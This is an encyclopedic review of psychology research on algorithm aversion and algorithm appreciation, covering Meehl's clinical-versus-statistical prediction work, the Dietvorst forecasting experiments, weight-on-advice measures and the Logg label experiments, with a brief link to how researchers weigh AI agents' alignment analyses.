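# Algorithm Aversion and Algorithm Appreciation in Expert Judgment

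## How reliance on algorithmic advice is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than on a human judge who is no more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it is labeled as coming from a person. Psychologists have found both in experiments. They use "algorithm" for any mechanical source of advice, from a two-variable regression formula to a large language model.

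The findings are relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. AI research agents, which plan and run studies, analyse the results and write them up with little human help, now produce alignment analyses, and experienced researchers have to decide how much to trust them. They may build on a mistake if they trust an analysis too much, but they waste good work if they trust it too little. Most of the evidence on how people decide how much to trust algorithmic advice comes from simpler tasks, such as forecasting a student's grades or guessing a stranger's weight.

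### Clinical and statistical prediction

The subject goes back to a quarrel in clinical psychology. Given a file of facts about a patient, a parolee or a college applicant, there are two ways to predict what the person will do. In clinical prediction a trained judge looks over the facts and forms an opinion. In statistical or mechanical prediction a fixed rule combines them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count as mechanical any scheme that gives precisely reproducible predictions, so a crude tally of favourable factors qualifies alongside a fitted equation. (A language model that answers the same question differently on two occasions would not qualify, though the looser word "algorithm" still covers it.)

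Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the existing comparisons in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. One of them concerned the first-term grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had the same two figures plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The equation's forecasts correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, while the counsellors' forecasts correlated 0.35 and 0.69. In passages excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counts 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict the criteria are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later wrote that the exception rested on inflated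 statistics and should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about these results in 1954, because nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he said he knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were.

Grove and Meehl recall "considerable anxiety" among clinicians, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) quotes Daniel Kahneman as writing that clinical psychologists met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief". In 1986 Meehl suggested several reasons for this reaction: many colleagues did not know the data, some feared for their jobs, and others felt that using an equation treats a patient like a white rat.

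Clinicians raised a substantive objection, which was that they overrule formulas because they know things about the case that the equation leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a professor a probability of 0.84 of going to the movies on Friday, and you then learn that the professor has a fractured femur and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl reply that where the clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often. If clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would beat it overall, and the studies show that they do not. Grove and Meehl concede a gap in this argument, however, because many disagreements arise when clinicians weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, and those errors could outweigh a small number of sound "broken leg" corrections. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two.

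*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Grove and Meehl, summarising the same studies, counted 64 that favoured the mechanical method, 64 that came out roughly even and 8 that favoured the clinician. A gap such as 60% correct against 50% was enough to count as a win. The mechanical method never had more information than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. It therefore seldom loses, even at a disadvantage, and it usually costs less. These results don't show that algorithms are better at judgment in general, because the studies covered only judgments that could be scored against an outcome.

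It also leaves open how people respond to an algorithm's advice when they see it. One study in Meehl's book came close to testing this. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 freshmen, and when they knew the formula's prediction, they tended to do worse than the formula alone, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Otherwise, the belief that experts distrust algorithms rested for decades on anecdotes like Meehl's. Logg and colleagues point out that these anecdotes became received wisdom before anyone tested them.

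### Choosing a forecaster

One way to measure reliance is to let people choose whether their own forecasts or an algorithm's will determine their pay. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 participants to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants used real applicants' files to forecast how each student had ranked among classmates on a measure that combined grades, peers' respect and later career success. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before making ten paid forecasts, participants chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine the bonus for all ten, which was a dollar for each estimate within five percentiles of the truth.

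The experimenters varied what people saw before making this choice. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how well they had done. Another saw how the model did on 15 applicants, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Comparing the groups shows how seeing the algorithm perform affects people's willingness to use it.

This method is attractive because participants' choices affect their earnings. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own, so those who bet on themselves gave up money on average. But the choice is binary, so it doesn't distinguish someone who narrowly preferred their own forecasts from someone who thought the model worthless. Logg and colleagues add that people can be so attached to an intuition that they follow it even while admitting that another judgment is more likely to be correct,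 so a choice may reflect something other than a low opinion of the algorithm.

### Weight on advice

The other main method, the judge–advisor task, allows for degrees. A person makes an estimate, receives advice and may then revise the estimate. The weight on advice, or WOA, is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

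In one of their experiments, Logg and colleagues showed people a photograph and asked how much the person in it weighed. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the actual weight. Suppose a participant first says 150 and, after reading the advice, says 155. The participant has moved 5 of the 13 pounds toward the advice, which gives a WOA of 5/13, or 0.38. Staying at 150 would give 0, and adopting 163 would give 1. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Because both groups received the same number, any difference in WOA between them must come from the label.

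Sometimes a participant's WOA falls outside this range. A participant who drops from 150 to 148 on hearing 163 has a WOA of −0.15, which researchers usually record as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, note that this practice biases averages towards finding that people take advice, though most revisions fall between the first estimate and the advice.

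Averages also hide how individuals respond to advice. A group mean of 0.38 could result from everyone moving 38% of the way towards the advice, or from 38% of people adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed over 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies with a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The mean may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular expert will respond to a particular piece of advice.

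### How much weight is enough

A low WOA is a mistake only if the advice deserved more weight. The usual benchmark is 0.5, which applies when the advice is an independent estimate from one other person who is about as good a judge as you are. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) describe an estimate as the truth plus a constant bias plus random error, and averaging reduces the random error. If one person guesses 150 pounds and another 174 when the truth is 164, their average of 162 is closer than either guess. When both err on the same side, the average is no worse than picking one at random.

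If two unbiased judges make independent and equally large errors, averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error of a single judge. A judge who gives the advisor's estimate a weight of only 0.3 reduces that error to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of its original value, a gain of 42% instead of 50%.

How much weight a participant should give advice depends on how accurate the advisor is compared with the participant. Advice from a better judge should get more than half the weight (a formula gives the exact amount), and Logg and colleagues argue that participants should fully adopt advice that pools the estimates of 314 people. A WOA of 0.5 can therefore be too low for one source and far too high for another.

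Under-reliance means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, and over-reliance means giving it more, including following advice that is wrong. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) defines both terms by the evidence available to the user. People under-rely when they reject useful AI despite credible evidence of its performance, and over-rely when they follow AI despite evidence that it is unreliable. Someone who had no way of knowing that a system was accurate may make less accurate judgments by ignoring it, but that doesn't make them unreasonable. Under either definition, how often people use a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately.

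Most people give too little weight to advice from anyone. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move 30–35% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets covering 17,296 people and found an average of 39%, though their checks for unpublished results suggest that the true figure may be lower. People moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Once other factors were taken into account, the actual accuracy of the advice did not predict how much weight people gave it.

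Why people do this is less clear. They know their own reasons better than the advisor's and tend to think well of their own judgment, but Soll and Mannes (2011) tested both explanations in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* and found neither adequate. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback about past accuracy. The tendency to ignore advice therefore seems to arise when one of the estimates is their own.

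Weight of advice (WOA) is hard to interpret on its own. If experts move 30% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate, they may well be under-relying on it, but they could be giving it the same weight they would give a colleague's estimate. To show algorithm aversion, an experiment needs a human advisor for comparison.

### Scoring probability forecasts

WOA measures how far people moved toward the advice, not whether moving made them more accurate. For a quantity such as a weight, accuracy can be measured by the distance from the true value. For a probability, researchers often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, over both possible outcomes. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 also gives a probability of 0.2 that it will not occur. If the event occurs, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it does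 not, the score is 1.28.

Lower scores are better. On this version of the scale, a perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. (Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every figure.) Logg and colleagues cite an average of 0.25 for the "superforecasters", the top performers in a US government-funded forecasting tournament, in their first week. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a sensible forecast of 20% scores badly whenever the event happens.

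### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Experiments on algorithmic advice differ in what they compare the algorithm with and in what participants know about it. Much of the apparent disagreement in the field comes from treating their results as answers to the same question.

Researchers can test whether people listen more to an algorithm or to another person by giving them identical advice and varying only its stated source. When people choose between an algorithm's forecast and their own, the result also reflects their general attachment to their own opinions. Someone who picks their own forecast may distrust algorithms or may just be overconfident. Dietvorst and colleagues addressed this with a further study in which the human forecaster was a past participant instead of the person choosing. The choice between an algorithm and oneself is still worth studying, since professionals with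 new software tools often face it.

The other source of confusion is when reliance is measured. People may accept an algorithm they know only by description and abandon it after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' claim was about reliance after people have seen the algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues object that later papers cite it as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, although participants who had not seen the model perform were often willing to use it. Logg and colleagues measured reliance before any feedback, arguing that many real forecasts, such as those of wars or the climate, cannot be checked for years. A researcher reading an AI agent's analysis of an open alignment problem may wait just as long to learn whether it is right, perhaps having seen the same agent make mistakes on something easier to check.

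## The case that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err

Dietvorst and colleagues begin with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug off this mistake, but many would hesitate to trust a GPS device again if it had suggested the detour. The researchers predicted that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They therefore expected people to reject an algorithm even after watching it outperform a human.

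### The five experiments

Three of the five experiments used the business school task. In the first, 361 participants saw the model's results, their own, both or neither. In the second, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, but the rule for paying the bonus varied. In the third, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment, and each saw exactly what that stranger had seen.

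The other two experiments had 410 and 1,036 online workers estimate where US states ranked, from 1 to 50, in the number of airline passengers who departed in 2011. The participants and the model had the same five facts about each state, including its population rank and its number of major airports. Everyone except the control group did ten practice rounds. Participants then bet on a single forecast, which paid a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

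The model forecast better than participants in both tasks. Its forecasts of students' success correlated 0.53 with the outcomes, compared with 0.16 for participants' forecasts. In the airline task, the correlations were 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for participants, and the model missed by about four ranks on average, compared with about eight for participants.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were still much less likely to bet on it. Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give how many people made each choice in the first business school experiment and the larger airline experiment. The table below shows these counts as percentages, along with participants' average confidence in the model, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

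| What participants saw first | Chose the model, business school | Chose the model, airline | Confidence in the model, business school | Confidence in the model, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 54% | 3.04 | 3.75 |
| Their own results | 63% | 60% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| The model's results | 26% | 44% | 2.49 | 3.34 |
| Both | 23% | 42% | 2.63 | 3.36 |

Seeing the model's results cut the share of participants who chose it from 64% to 24% in the business school experiment and from 57% to 43% in the airline experiment. Participants' choices did not detectably change when they saw their own results, although they made larger errors than the model. Confidence in the model fell significantly in all four experiments that compared people who had seen its forecasts with people who had not. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of the four, the one in which the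 human was a stranger.

Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and a human's, and 610 of them saw the model do better. People who had seen both were still among the least likely to choose the model. In the first business school experiment, these participants estimated that the model came within five percentiles of the truth 37% of the time and that they did 32% of the time, but only 23% of them had bet on the model. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People seem to want an algorithm to be clearly better before they give up human judgment for it.

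### How well the finding holds up

The table supports Logg and colleagues' point that people did not distrust the model from the start. Among participants who had seen no forecasts, about two thirds of the business school group chose the model, and the airline group split almost evenly.

The size of the effect also varies. Seeing the model's results lowered the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in one experiment and by about 14 in the other. The business school participants were in their early twenties on average and worked in a university laboratory, while the airline participants were about ten years older and worked online. The number of forecasts at stake and the payment rule also differed, so it is hard to say what explains the gap. Neither experiment set out to recruit professional forecasters.

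The smaller airline experiment gives the weakest support for the claim that people reject a model they have seen outperform human forecasts. People who had seen both sets of forecasts chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen its forecasts (p = .030, below the conventional threshold of .05). When the researchers kept only those who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts, the difference was no longer significant (p = .111). This removed just seven people, so the original result was fragile.

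Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment because similar studies before the smaller one had produced some weaker results. In the larger sample, the effect did hold among people who had seen the model outperform the human (p = .002), as it had in the first business school experiment (p < .001) and in the one with a stranger's forecasts (p = .022). The result of the smaller airline experiment therefore looks weak but in the same direction as the others, and the effect in that task is probably real but modest.

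Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. The control group, who had seen no results, expected the model to come within five percentiles 47% of the time, but its average earnings of $1.78 over ten forecasts imply that it did so about 18% of the time. Participants who had watched the model expected 28%, which was still too high but much closer. Those who had seen their own results expected to come within five percentiles themselves 27% of the time, compared with 37% in the control group and a true figure of about 14%. By this measure, seeing results lowered confidence in both forecasters, but more in the model.

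Attachment to one's own judgment could also explain some of these choices. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz, in *Not So Averse After All*, replace the usual measure of algorithm aversion, which asks people to abandon their own forecasts for an algorithm's. But in the experiment with a stranger's forecasts, seeing the model still made people less likely to choose it, so attachment cannot be the whole explanation. Attachment probably adds to the aversion, because participants bet on the model more often over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

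The paper has few direct replications for one so well known. *Replication report resources*, a set of course notes on repeating the airline experiment, lists only one published replication, in which Jung and Seiter (2021) repeated the larger airline experiment and found an effect of similar size. If that list is complete, nobody has published a replication of the business school experiment, which produced the much larger effect.

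Experiments with other designs have had similar results. According to the review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Prahl and Van Swol found in 2017 that people rely less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgment. In Berger and colleagues' *Watch Me Improve* (2021), people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisors they did not know. They relied on the two differently only when the advisors were familiar and had made mistakes.

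In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers. Participants showed no aversion to algorithms. This counts against a general dislike of algorithms, but the experiment did not test how people respond to an algorithm after it errs.

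### Why an algorithm's errors might count for more

One explanation, which Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2002 for automated aids, is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. An error therefore surprises them and suggests that the machine is faulty, whereas they already expect people to make mistakes.

Participants in the larger airline experiment expected too much of the model. The control group thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was 6. But they were at least as unrealistic about themselves, expecting 17 when they got about 2. Experience roughly halved both expectations, to 15 among people who had seen the model's forecasts and 8 among people who had seen their own. Inflated expectations may explain why people were disappointed in the model, but not why they still chose their own forecasts, since their expectations of themselves were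 just as inflated.

Einhorn had suggested a different explanation in 1986, that people accept that an algorithm will always make some errors but believe that a human could be perfect. The airline data count against this, because every group thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. Even among participants who thought the model would be perfect more often than they would, those who had seen its forecasts chose it less often (55%) than those who had not (63%, p = .027).

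Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) later argued in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Someone with this preference will take risks for the chance of a near-perfect answer.

Suppose an algorithm always misses by 4 points, while a person is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 points the other half. The person's average error is 4.5 points, so the algorithm is better on average. But if displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes a displeasure of √4 = 2 every time, while the person causes none half the time and √9 = 3 the other half, for an average of 1.5. Anyone who feels this way about errors will choose the person. Many statistical models are instead fitted by minimising squared error, which penalises large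 misses especially heavily. By that measure, the algorithm averages 16 and the person 40.5.

The same curve implies that people will be less willing to use algorithms where outcomes are hard to predict. Under the square-root rule, cutting a forecast's error from 2 points to 0 is worth 1.41, but cutting it from 12 points to 10 is worth only 0.30. Even the best algorithm makes large errors in an unpredictable setting, so people get little satisfaction when it is somewhat more accurate than a human.

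In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when the task was more unpredictable. People also preferred methods whose performance varied more, other things being equal. According to Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, participants in one experiment paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect, although other models offered the same average performance and expected earnings. In another, participants turned to their own forecasts as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

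Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 more studies of the same preference. Some of the evidence comes from forecasts people make themselves. If a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with a mean of 3.2 and a most likely value of 5, a forecaster who wants to keep squared errors small should predict 3.2, even though that answer can never be exactly right. Participants tended to predict the most likely value. Dietvorst offers several possible reasons, including that people may remember past forecasts simply as right or wrong, and that they have long experience of contests that reward only the winner. The studies do not establish which of these reasons matter.

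Diminishing sensitivity isn't specific to machines, so it should lead people to choose an erratic algorithm over a steady human as readily as the reverse. It works against algorithms only when people think a human is more likely to give a near-perfect answer, and participants in the 2015 airline experiments thought the model was more likely to. Diminishing sensitivity may well help explain why people resist algorithms in unpredictable settings, but it can't fully explain why these participants turned away from the model after watching it perform.

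People may also be comparing the algorithm with a performance target when they should be comparing it with the human. In later work described by Chicago Booth, Dietvorst argues that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough to meet some target. In one study, participants who had learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This fits the airline results well, since an algorithm can beat a human by a wide margin and still fall short of what people had hoped for.

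Beliefs about learning may matter too. In four of the 2015 experiments, participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but credited the model with weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. If people expect a human to learn from an error and an algorithm to keep repeating it, the same mistake gives them more reason to distrust the algorithm. Prahl and Van Swol's *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017) reports that people felt they had much more in common with a human advisor than with an automated one, although they had no relationship with either.

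### Showing that the algorithm can learn

If people object to algorithms because they think algorithms can't learn, evidence of learning should help. *Watch Me Improve* tested this and found that the difference between familiar human and algorithmic advisors disappeared when an advisor demonstrated that it could learn. This is encouraging for systems that improve, but a fixed regression formula like the one in the MBA task doesn't learn. Dietvorst has suggested that people may think a machine-learning system is more likely to make a near-perfect forecast than a fixed algorithm with the same record, though he had not tested this.

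### Letting people adjust the forecasts

The best-supported remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm's output slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast how high school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test. Participants learned that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to use all of the model's forecasts unchanged or none of them, 32% chose the model. The share rose to 76% among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% among people who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both groups made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could change nothing.

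Once people could adjust a model's forecasts, the size of the adjustment allowed hardly affected whether they chose the model. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model they could not adjust, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Moving a forecast by two percentiles can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5, and people with that option moved forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They seem to have cared more about having some say in the forecast than about fixing its errors.

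In both of these experiments, participants knew the model's average error but had not seen it get forecasts wrong. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off the forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group used the model in some way.

Among people who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not adjust it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because those who could not adjust the model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate theirs would be.

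Limiting adjustments also protected accuracy. In the second round, people who could move the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2). People who adjusted it freely missed by 20.3, and people who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in skill. But people offered the limited option also did better overall than people offered the free one, whichever method they then chose.

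Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use another person's. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between their own forecasts and those of either a model or another person, and told them that the model or other person missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The option to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person from 21% to 41%. Even without that option, people were more than twice as likely to give up their own forecasts for the model's as for another person's. Reading that an algorithm is imperfect does not seem to be enough to make people prefer a human, and the aversion in the 2015 experiments may depend on seeing the errors happen.

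Other researchers have replicated the finding that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts reduces aversion. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, found that aversion fell significantly when people could change the algorithm's results. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. When people could not change these predictions, 51% chose the model, compared with 74% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

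In this experiment, people who could adjust the model's predictions freely did no worse than people who could adjust them only within a limit. Their average errors were 100 and 110 bicycles respectively, which was not a significant difference. People who could not adjust the predictions had an average error of 128. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Tight limits are therefore not always necessary, and they could do harm when a forecaster has important information that the algorithm doesn't use.

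### Explaining how the algorithm works

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or humidity, affected the model's predictions. The model added these effects together, so the graphs showed exactly how it worked. Among people who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose it, compared with 60% of those who did not, but the difference was not significant (p = .724). People who saw the graphs also made slightly smaller errors, but that difference was not significant either.

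The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 180 people making the choice, a difference of 4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 14 points. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants also saw the graphs before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied the graphs. They explained how the model worked in general, which may do little to help someone decide whether to trust a particular prediction.

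## The case that people prefer algorithmic advice

Members of the public who know nothing about an algorithm's record often give more weight to its advice than to advice from other people. Logg and colleagues found this in several experiments, most of which varied only whether the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm or from people.

### The same number under two labels

The first was the weight-guessing experiment described earlier, with 202 participants. Both labels on the advice were true, because the advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, and averaging is a very simple algorithm.

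Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from people. The advice was only a pound off, so moving further towards it made people more accurate. It also made them more confident. The chance they gave of their estimate being within 10 pounds of the truth rose from 71% to 80% in the algorithm group, but only from 71% to 75% in the human group.

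The researchers then chose tasks in which taste and feeling matter more. In one, 215 people forecast where ten songs would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100. In another, 286 people read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. The advice was the average of 275 people's forecasts for the songs and 48 people's forecasts for the dates.

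| Task | WOA, algorithm label | WOA, human label |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song ranks | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Labeling the advice as an algorithm's increased people's reliance on it by about half in two of these tasks and by three quarters in the other. In the weight task, people who were better with numbers relied on the algorithm slightly more. Age made no difference, though half the participants were 28 or younger.

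These results surprised other researchers. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the attraction experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the results. More accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning $100. On average, they expected participants to give advice from people 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm, but participants gave it 0.12 less. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students. The academics saw both labels side by side, while each participant had seen only one. This may have led the academics to expect a larger difference, but it doesn't explain why they got the direction wrong.

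### Choosing an algorithm over another person and over oneself

Someone who sees only one source of advice has nothing to compare it with, so the preference might disappear when people can choose between two. Logg and colleagues tested this with 154 people from a university's participant pools, using the same photograph but with one past participant as the human advisor instead of a group. People who were assigned an advisor gave the advice a weight of 0.50 if it came from the algorithm and 0.35 if it came from the person. Of the 52 people who could choose their advisor, 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

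The next experiment used Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task, but participants saw no forecasts before choosing. The 403 participants chose which estimate of one state's rank would determine their bonus. When choosing between a statistical model's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the model's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

The model was the same in both conditions, and participants were about equally confident in it (3.80 and 3.72 on a five-point scale). The drop from 88% to 66% must therefore come from how people felt about the human estimate. Roughly one person in five would give up a stranger's estimate for the model's, but not their own. In a study that offered only the choice between the model's estimate and their own, these people would appear averse to algorithms when they are in fact attached to their own judgment.

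Overconfidence explains some of this attachment. Participants rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86 and in another participant's at 2.53. The gap is small compared with the drop in choices, so some people may simply have wanted their pay to depend on their own work.

The 88% figure probably overstates how much people prefer algorithms in general. Participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, while the human alternative was an anonymous participant. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that, across a range of settings, people split about equally when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not.

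### Preferring the algorithm and still under-relying on it

People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues showed this in a further experiment with 671 people, who did another visual estimation task. This time the two sources of advice differed in quality. Some participants read that their advice came from one person, picked at random from 314 people who had taken part in an earlier study. Others read that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314.

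A participant who is about as good a judge as the others should count their own guess equally with each of theirs. They should therefore give the algorithm's advice, which pools 314 guesses, a weight of 314/315, or almost 1, and advice from one person a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the algorithm 0.34 and the person 0.24. Although they gave the algorithm more weight, they underweighted it by 0.66, compared with only 0.26 for the person.

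If the guesses are unbiased, independent and equally accurate, a weight of 0.34 on the pooled advice leaves 0.66² + 0.34²/314 = 0.44 of the squared error in a participant's first guess, while adopting the advice outright would leave almost none. Under the same assumptions, a weight of 0.24 on one person's advice leaves 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.64, and the best possible result is 0.50. Real crowds share some biases, so full adoption would help less than this, but participants still gave up most of the advantage of having 314 estimates instead of one.

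The gap between the two sources was also no larger than in the earlier experiments, where the advice was identical. Participants seem to have responded to the word "algorithm" much more than to the number of people behind the advice.

### Expert systems

Well before machine learning became common, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) studied expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*. Their 84 participants judged an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser who gave the same arguments. Participants also thought a problem was easier when the advice was given as if-then rules and they believed it came from an expert system.

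In a second experiment, reported in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), 36 of 71 participants agreed with the system every time it gave wrong advice. Logg and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the preference for expert systems survived visible errors, which may seem to contradict the finding that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err. Compared with the 35 participants who disagreed at least once, the 36 reported less mental effort, remembered less about the cases and found them easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system.

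These people could have noticed the errors but probably didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned the correct answers, so they could not miss the model's mistakes. The two findings are compatible because people may lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, but also trust it too much to check for them.

### Harder tasks and bad advice

People might rely on an algorithm more when they find a task difficult. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested this in three experiments with about 1,500 people, who estimated the size of crowds in photographs, from 15 people to 5,000. Participants received advice from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct answer.

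In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight people gave to advice by 0.11 for easy pictures and by a further 0.04 for hard ones. In the second, where each participant received advice from both the algorithm and the crowd, the label made no detectable difference for easy pictures, and people favoured the algorithm only for hard ones. The label's additional effect on hard pictures was consistent across all three experiments, between 0.035 and 0.038, but it was small compared with the effect of difficulty itself. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones.

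Other researchers have not always found this. Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people thought the weight task was and how much they relied on advice, and Bogert and colleagues cite a study in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that their own test is stronger because they controlled difficulty directly, by cropping each easy picture from a hard one.

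In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. The larger drop reduced the algorithm's advantage but did not remove it. This looks like a mild form of the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues found, although participants could apparently judge the advice only against the photographs.

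### Objections to the label experiments

The "algorithm" in Logg and colleagues' first experiments was an average of human guesses. They chose it so that they could truthfully describe the same number as advice from an algorithm or from people. Because the quality of the advice was identical, the experiments measure what people expect of an algorithm. Most people seem to know roughly what an algorithm is. When the researchers asked 226 people to define the word, 42% described mathematics or calculation and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure.

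The choice of human advisor is a more serious problem. An average of many guesses is usually much more accurate than a single guess, but participants may not have known this. They gave the average of past participants' guesses a weight of 0.30 in the first experiment and one person's guess a weight of 0.35 in the second. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but participants do not seem to have given the average any extra weight. Some of their apparent preference for algorithms may come from underestimating how accurate an average of many guesses is.

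The human advisors were also ordinary participants. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and that this preference may be stronger than the preference for algorithms they found. Their participants were mostly members of the public, and the national security professionals in their last experiment gave little weight to advice from any source.

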